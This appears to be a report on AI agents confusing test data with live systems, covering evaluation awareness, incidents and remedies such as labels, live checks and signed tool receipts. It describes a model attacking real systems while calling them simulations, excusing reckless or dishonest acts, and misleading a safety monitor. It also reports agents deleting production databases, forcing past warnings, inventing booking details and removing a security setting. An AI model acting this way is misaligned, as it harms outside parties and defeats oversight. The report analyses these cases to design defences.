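Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. An early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), measured it by showing models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92.

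The study showed that models could often detect tests, but newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Its score also measures how well a model ranks cases by how likely they are to be tests, but not how sure the model has to be that it is in a test before it acts. A model could rank nearly every case correctly and still wipe a live database if it treated a 70% chance of being in a test as enough to go ahead.

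Models now suggest, unprompted, that they may be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, considered that it might be under test. A model that readily suspects tests may still misjudge whether a system is real. Anthropic asked nine models about the incident sessions, where the systems were real. On the Mythos 5 and research-model sessions, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of replies, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so in 22% or fewer. On the Opus 4.7 session, nearly every model recognized the company as real almost every time. Whether a model recognizes a real system thus depends heavily on what the session looks like.

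The incident records show which cues the models used:

| Cue | How a model interpreted it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A fictional company and no internet access meant that everything reachable was simulated | The person who wrote the prompt can be wrong |
| The date | Mythos 5 took the year 2026 as proof that someone had staged the environment | Training data ends before people use the model, so the correct date can look like the future |
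| Certificates | Mythos 5 didn't recognize the organizations vouching for its connections and called them fake | The organizations were genuine |
| Speed and gaps | The research model took a very fast reply and a missing public dataset as signs of a replica | Live services can store replies for reuse, and their owners remove data |
| Names | Opus 4.7 took a matching company name as a sign that the company was in the exercise | Fictional and real companies can share a name |
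| Writing style | Messages from simulated people can read as if a language model wrote them | Real people also use language models to write |

Several of these cues are details that seem slightly odd. Noticing such details would also help an agent detect test material, where unlikely dates and missing records are common. An agent trained to distrust them would probably report fewer fixture values as facts, but it might also be quicker to dismiss an unusual live system as a mock.

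Simulated training may encourage models to trust seeded data, but it may also have made some too ready to conclude that they are in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may favour that conclusion when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or program wasn't real. It was correct about the website, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell real systems from simulated ones. The evidence that training encourages this error is mixed, because the excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on.

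### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

When a model writes "this is a simulation" and then attacks, the record alone doesn't show why it attacked, because several explanations would leave the same words. The obvious one is that the belief led to the attack. The model may also have already been intent on finishing the task and come up with the belief as a justification, or it may have written the sentence out of habit, without it affecting what the model did.

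Changing the evidence helps show whether a belief drives an action. If it does, evidence that weakens the belief should make the action less common. This happened with the research model. Added evidence made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that its target might be real, but its actions barely changed, so the simulation claim was at most a small part of what drove them. The belief may still have been sincere. A defender of the July explanation could argue that a model can write "might be real" while thinking a simulation much more likely, and Mythos 5 did stop when told plainly that the server was live. But even a sincere belief would not justify acting on it when being wrong would harm outsiders.

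A monitor that takes such statements at face value can miss actions it would otherwise flag. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses a model to look for sabotage and recklessness, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the references to a simulation led it to conclude that no one was at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's session, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it was causing.

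The same caution applies to the deleted databases. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed, which is a reason to suspect it held a false belief about the volume, but replays would be better evidence. An investigator could rerun the agent from just before the deletion, with an added line showing that production used the volume. If the agent then left the volume alone, the false belief probably contributed to the deletion. If it deleted the volume anyway, the explanation it gave Crane would be wrong or incomplete.

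In the Supabase case, the investigator would need two sets of replays, one that labels the address as production's and another that states that Prisma erases any shadow database. If the agent stopped only after seeing the label, it had probably mistaken the live database for a spare one. If it stopped only after reading about the erasure, it had probably known which database it was using but misunderstood the command.

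## Labels, checks and separation that could prevent it

A developer can make an agent less likely to go wrong by labeling test data in advance, using the same label an investigator can add to a replay to find the cause of an error. Programmers already have several conventions for marking data as invented, but they designed these conventions for people and programs, not for language models.

### Markers that people already use

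*Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) set aside four endings for internet names (`.test`, `.example`, `.invalid` and `.localhost`) and listed three domains for use in examples: `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org`. Eastlake and Panitz worried that code written for a closed test network might later run on the public internet, and that even examples from documentation "can end up being coded and released". If such code contacts `example.com`, it doesn't disturb a real company.

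*IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) reserves numerical addresses beginning with 192.0.2, 198.51.100 or 203.0.113 for use in examples, so nobody will ever receive one. IANA's official registry, *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space*, lists the 192.0.2 block as not valid for sending or receiving traffic. The paper also mentions a block beginning with 128.66 that older examples used but nobody ever reserved, so an address from it may look like an example and still belong to a real organization.

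Payment and health systems have their own markers for test data. The payment company Stripe issues separate keys for testing, which begin with `sk_test_`, and its replies contain a field called `livemode` that is false for test payments. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, has the code HTEST for labelling a record as test data.

| Marker | What it guarantees | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
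| Email address at `example.com` | The address belongs to no real customer | A count or summary leaves out the addresses |
| Reserved numerical address | No machine on the public internet should have it | A count or summary leaves it out |
| Payment test key or flag | The payment moved no money | A program saves only the amount and the date |
| Test label on a health record | Someone marked the record as test data | An export leaves out the record's metadata |
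| Directory name such as `tests/` | Nothing, since it is only a habit | Someone moves the file or loads it into a database |

A test-data marker is much more informative when it is present than when it is missing. An address at `example.com` is strong evidence that a customer isn't real, but an ordinary-looking address is only weak evidence that a customer is real, because many seed scripts use such addresses. The name `localhost` is weaker evidence of a test system than it seems. It refers to whichever machine runs the command, so on a production server it can mean the production database. Engineers also set up tunnels that connect a local address to a remote database, so an agent on a laptop could reach production through `localhost`.

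Researchers don't seem to have tested whether models heed reserved names and addresses, payment flags or health-record labels. The closest evidence is that Metadata Reasoner never chose a table whose name ended in `_test`, but it had been instructed to check data quality.

In the enterprise-plan example, the agent asked the database for a count, so the result included none of the markers in the rows. A second query could check one marker by counting how many of the 12 customers have an email address at a reserved domain. If all 12 do, they almost certainly came from a seed script, whereas 3 out of 4,310 would probably be employees' test accounts in a live system. The query needs no access to production, but it works only if the seed script's author used reserved domains.

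### Which remedies would have caught the wrong answers

The table lists five remedies, starting with the one that depends most on the model's cooperation.

| Remedy | Catches the count of 12 from the seeded database? | Catches the limit of 100 from `.env.example`? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule about sources | Probably, if the agent checks its connection first | Yes, if the agent follows the rule |
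| Label on each tool result | Yes, if the agent heeds it | Yes, if the agent heeds it |
| Required check of the live system | Yes | Yes |
| Record linking each claim to a tool call | Only if the record includes the environment | Only if the record shows that the file is an example |
| Separate databases and credentials | No | No |

Separation is the best protection against accidental deletion, but it would not have helped the manager, whose problem arose partly because the agent had access only to the development copy.

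### A rule about which source settles which question

A rule such as "trust the code over the documentation" fails because the right source depends on the question. The following draft separates three kinds of fact:

Before an agent states a fact about a system, it should decide whether the fact concerns intended behaviour, current configuration or current data. For intended behaviour, or what the program should do, it should use the specification and then the tests, and report both if they disagree. For current configuration, or the settings production uses now, it should read the production servers, and rely on a default in the code only after checking that nothing overrides it. For current data, or the records production holds now, it should query the production database after confirming that its connection reaches it. Fixtures, mocks, seed data and example files are never evidence of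 current configuration or current data. If the agent cannot reach the right source, it should say so and name the source of any other value it gives.

The manager's question about customers is about current data, and the one about the rate limit is about current configuration. Under this rule, the agent should reject 100 as the limit because it saw that the value came from `.env.example`. If a README gave the limit as 600, the agent could report that figure with its source, but not as a confirmed setting. The agent could still use a test to explain what happens to a customer who exceeds the limit.

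The count is harder because the agent has to look up where its database client connects, so the rule mentions the connection explicitly. General reminders tend to have little effect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) told models to "be aware of the time elapsed" when deciding whether to repeat an old lookup, and the reminder had almost no effect.

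Specific rules can work much better, as Xu and Wu's single sentence did for coding conventions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that required new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The agents had finished a task correctly and then received a false complaint about it. They damaged their correct work in 41.9% of runs without the rule and 13.2% with it. These figures combine two models in four agent programs. Every complaint was false, so the experiment can't show whether the rule also makes agents reject justified complaints.

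### Labels on tool results

The program that runs an agent's tools usually knows more about a result than it passes on to the model. It could attach a label like this to the customer count:

```
result:       12
environment:  development (NOT production)
database:     app_dev at localhost:5432
contents:     unknown
read at:      2026-12-05 10:42
```

This program has to add the label because the reply may contain no sign that it is test data. The mock services in *ClawsBench*, for instance, copy the addresses, data formats and error codes of the real services.

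An experiment on dates suggests that the wording "NOT production" is more useful than a hostname alone. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up on May 6. The user returned a month or more after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. The right answer treats the appointment as past, but the models often told the user to prepare for it. The researchers changed only how the model learned the date. The table compares each method with matched runs in which the model had to look up the date itself.

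| What the model received | Wrong answers when it had to look up the date | Wrong answers with this information |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Today's date as a completed clock lookup | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A statement that the appointment date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The model has to infer what a hostname such as `db-dev-2` implies, as it does with the date, whereas the label "NOT production" states the conclusion directly. This may also be why the reliability ratings on search results had so little effect, since the model still has to infer from "low reliability" whether the result is wrong.

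Even after the conclusion was stated, 54% of the models' answers used wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing showed that the user had attended. Some of that wording was hedged. Similarly, an agent that reads "NOT production" could stop reporting 12 and guess another number, so the label works best with a rule for what to do when the agent can't access the right source.

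Adding such labels takes very little time. *TWS-V* (2026), a system for agents that operate software by clicking on a screen, records the source, context and time of the evidence behind each action in about 0.16 milliseconds. When it can't establish the timing, it records "unknown" instead of treating the evidence as valid. A database label needs the same option for when the tool can't identify the environment, because the model might treat a blank field as production.

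A field study suggests that this label would be useful in practice. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at a large company. In one, the agent began by examining a test system to explain a problem in the live one, though it was also pursuing an unrelated old problem at the time. It wrote "I was on sandbox", apparently after someone pointed this out, and switched to production. Pinto lists "explicit environment context" as the information it lacked. He directed the agent himself and was the only person to classify its mistakes.

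### A check of the live system before the answer

A label still leaves the agent to decide how to treat the data. A stricter design blocks any claim about the system's current state until the agent has read the live source.

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) compared several ways of handling a file that changes after an agent has read it. They planted a false fact in a file, restored the true version after the agent had read it, and graded the agent's answer against the restored file. Each model attempted 40 questions.

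| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 correct | 15 correct | 24 correct |
| The agent received an alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the change before it could answer | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software corrected the old text or made the agent read the file again | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to look again. GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Requiring the agent to view the change was more reliable but nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 5's token use. The automatic correction used fewer tokens than doing nothing, though it detected only edits made through one tool.

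However, automatic correction would not have fixed the enterprise-plan answer, because it only makes the agent's copy match the source the agent read. If someone changed the seed script to create 15 enterprise customers, the software would replace 12 with 15, and the agent would still give the manager a wrong number. The check has to start from the manager's question, which is about production, rather than from the source the agent used.

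Rereading the same source has a similar weakness. *RIVA* (2026), a system that looks for differences between a planned and an actual configuration, requires a different tool for each check of the same property. To find out whether a machine is reachable, it might ping the machine and also send it a message. The company's agent could compare the database count with the number of enterprise invoices in the billing system. This comparison would still fail if both tools took their addresses from the same development settings.

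*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes a function that looked for a file in three places, but in production the file was in none of them. All the function's tests passed because their fixtures had the same wrong layout. The study recommends testing on the target system, where the real layout would have exposed the mistake.

A live check can also return old information. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that in a distributed system, a read made to verify a change may still show the state before it. Many companies answer such queries from a copy of the production database that lags behind by seconds or more. The lag hardly matters for a customer count, but it does for an agent confirming a setting it has just changed. Replacement evidence also needs checking. In a stress test of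 *TWS-V*, an agent made 18 invalid clicks when it accepted the first refreshed position on the screen, and none when a second check was added. An agent that discovers it is on the development copy and reconnects should likewise confirm that it hasn't reached staging.

The main objection to live checks is that they need access, which carries its own risks. In Pinto's study, production was behind a private network and an identity system. The agent could write database queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only connection, and did so 28 times in ten days. In another incident, the agent had to release new code to production just to see which process was holding a lock. Pinto recommends a read-only, audited service for specific questions that works within the existing security controls.

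To answer the manager's questions, such a service might only need to return the number of customers on each plan and a short list of settings that aren't secret. If the company doesn't want to provide even that, a required check still prevents the error, because the check fails and the agent has to answer that it can't see production.

### Records that link each claim to a tool call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's statements against a record of what its tools returned. It works as follows:

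1. The model requests a tool call, and the surrounding program carries it out.
2. The program writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and short fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one.
3. The model receives the output and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and tags each claim as a direct result, an inference, a report from an outside source, a statement that nothing was found, or an opinion.
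4. The program compares each claim with the receipt it cites and shows the user how well the evidence supports it.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without. It reportedly detected 91% of the errors, raised a false alarm on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer.

| Planted error | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The agent reports a count without running a query | 94.2% |
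| False claim that nothing was found | The query returns 12 rows, and the agent reports none | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | The output gives a price of $40, and the agent reports $45 | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | The query returns 12 rows, and the agent reports 15 | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a result | The agent reads a complaint and states that the customer will leave | 82.3% |
| Invented source | The agent cites a web page that it never opened | 78.4% |

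These figures call for some caution. The six kinds of error were equally common, so their detection rates should average to the overall rate, but they average 87% instead. There were 200 errors of each kind, so a single run could only produce rates in multiples of 0.5%, which rules out a figure such as 94.2%. The errors were artificial, and errors that agents make on their own may be harder to detect.

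More importantly, none of the six is a wrong-source error. The enterprise agent did run the query, and the result was 12, so the receipt would match the claim and the manager might see the answer marked "Fully Verified". Basu acknowledges that a receipt is still valid when a tool returns wrong data. The fingerprint of the input wouldn't help, because the database address came from a stored setting and was not part of the model's request.

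The remedy is to add the environment to the signed receipt and compare it with the system the claim describes. A claim about production would then need a receipt from production. This comparison is the source check from the definition of a grounded claim, and the receipt already performs the value check. An exact quotation can't replace the source check. *TRACER* (2026) requires every sentence to cite a passage that matches a tool's output character for character, and the agent could meet that requirement by citing "12". TRACER's rules also require the passage to contain enough information to support the sentence. A bare number doesn't, but someone or something has to judge that. Wang and colleagues want records of this kind to become basic infrastructure for agents, though they describe the research so far as fragmented.

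### Separate databases and credentials

Separation limits what an agent can do by mistake. If its credentials work only on the development database, it can't delete production records, even when it misidentifies the database it's connected to.

Madden argues that weaker protections fail because agents bypass them. When a command stops with a warning, the error message often names the option that overrides it, such as `--force`, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. In one case he describes, a request for a new database field ended with 87 deleted tables because the settings file pointed at production. He therefore prefers to remove the dangerous commands and, eventually, to have a remote service make changes to production so that neither the agent nor the developer holds the credentials.

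Madden's new version of Prisma also stores a marker in each database that identifies the version of its structure. Every planned change specifies the version it starts from and will not run on any other. He presents this as protection against a wrong address, but if the development and production databases are at the same version, a change meant for one will still run on the other.

A marker that names the environment would close this gap. A team could put a one-row table in each database containing the word "development" or "production", and every tool could read it before doing anything else. Because the marker is inside the database, tools can still read it when a setting elsewhere is wrong. But a staging database refreshed from production every night would also receive the word "production", so the refresh script has to change it each time.

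Separation alone would have left both of the manager's answers wrong. It may even make wrong-source errors more common, since an agent without access to production can only find test data. Developers can reduce that risk by naming the tool `query_development_database` instead of `query_database`. They can also choose placeholders that don't look like real settings. If `.env.example` had contained `API_RATE_LIMIT=SET_ON_SERVER` instead of 100, the agent would have had no number to report.

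### How sure should an agent be?

When an agent can't identify a source for certain, the right decision depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a value describes the real system, *F* the cost of trusting false data and *D* the cost of doubting real data. Trusting the value costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and doubting it costs *p* × *D*. The agent should therefore treat the data as real only if

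(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *D*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose that a wrong rate limit takes the company 200 minutes of apologies and repairs, while a needless caveat takes the manager 10 minutes to check. The agent should then leave out the caveat only if the chance that the rate limit is right is above 200 / 210, or about 95%. The threshold for treating a database as real when deciding whether to delete it is far lower, about 1 in 3,000 by the earlier calculation.

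Often the agent can check instead of guessing. A check that settles the question is worth making if it takes less time than the better of the two guesses would lose on average, which is the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *F* and *p* × *D*. At even odds, with the reporting figures above, these are 100 and 5 minutes. Any check that takes less than 5 minutes is therefore worth making, including reading the database's address, which takes seconds.

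Models may not make this decision well even with the right numbers. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The costs were explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. Telling the models the exact probabilities corrected some errors but caused new ones. It may be safer for developers to set the thresholds in software.

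### Suspicion or better labels

General suspicion changes how much evidence an agent demands, but it doesn't make test data easier to recognize. Suppose agents see 100 test values and 100 real ones, all unlabeled. Of the test values, 40 look odd, 40 ordinary and 20 convincing. Of the real values, 10 look odd, 40 ordinary and 50 convincing. A trusting agent doubts only the odd values, and a suspicious agent also doubts the ordinary ones. Now suppose that clear labels identify 80% of each group and the agents heed them. Assume again that trusting a test value wastes 200 minutes and doubting a real one wastes 10.

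| Agent | Test values trusted | Real values doubted | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, no labels | 60 | 10 | 12,100 |
| Suspicious, no labels | 20 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Doubts everything, no labels | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Trusting, with labels | 12 | 2 | 2,420 |
| Suspicious, with labels | 4 | 10 | 900 |
| Doubts everything without a label | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Without labels, suspicion prevents 40 false values and causes 40 needless doubts. This is still worthwhile here because a false value does 20 times as much harm as a needless doubt. Labels reduce both kinds of error, however suspicious the agent is. With these invented numbers, treating everything without a label as unverified does the least harm. In practice, a manager who saw a caveat on every answer would soon stop reading them, so needless doubts would do more harm.

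Cheng and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. They asked people when an agent should repeat an old lookup, such as a stock price check, and when it could rely on the earlier result. They then tested 18 models, all since superseded. Adding the time to each message made most models repeat lookups more often, whether or not people wanted this. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%. Further training on the people's choices improved the small models substantially.

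A timestamp is a label too, so a label doesn't automatically reduce both kinds of error. The model also has to infer what the label implies for the question. In one of Su and colleagues' conditions, a clear cue in the question prevented both errors. The user asked for advice as of a named date, and all five models treated the appointment as upcoming in all 70 answers for a date before it and in none of the 69 for a date after it.

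### Labels that fail and agents that ignore them

Labels can become wrong when a system's role changes, so a company that turns its staging system into the new production system has to update every label that depended on the old address. An attacker can also forge a label, or a false one can be copied in by accident. For example, a fixture that contains a line from a real server log may include the words `environment: production`. This is another reason to keep source information in structured data, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* proposes. The program that opens the connection should write the label, and the model should not be able to change it.

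Even a correct label could encourage carelessness. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that couldn't open a booking site. The agent concluded that it was in "a demo/test environment", decided to invent the reservation details and set out to add the flights to the user's calendar. It was in a test, but it would have done real harm if it had drawn the same conclusion about a live calendar. A label such as "development data, not evidence about production" is safer than "test environment" because it limits what the agent may conclude without suggesting that its actions have no consequences.

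The hardest objection to answer is that a model may identify a cue and then act against it. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers with readable reasoning. In 116 of them, the model wrote that an appointment had passed and then told the user to prepare for it. The rate varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 84.

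Agents also ignore useful information that they didn't expect. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents would come across them. In one set of tasks, the documentation described a command that would reveal the whole solution. The agents saw this description in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent might have good reasons not to use a leaked solution, so this doesn't prove that it would overlook a warning, but it does show that agents don't always use the information they see.

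A gate is a program that blocks an action until the agent meets a condition, so it doesn't rely on the model to act on what it notices. Mao and colleagues tested one that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again. It reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 11.9%, and a version that activated only when the session showed signs of trouble reduced it to 10.8%. The written rule had already reduced it to 13.2%, so the gates added fairly little on average. But a gate can still stop an agent that recognizes a danger and acts anyway. In one run without a gate, GPT-5.6-Sol recognized that a website needed a particular security setting, then deleted the setting and took the site's secure connection offline.

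A gate for wrong-source errors would have to check the agent's sentences as well as its commands. It could hold back any claim about production that isn't backed by a record from production, but it would first have to identify those claims, and a claim like "We have 12 enterprise customers" doesn't mention production. The gate would therefore have to treat every statement about the company as a claim about production unless the agent names another source.
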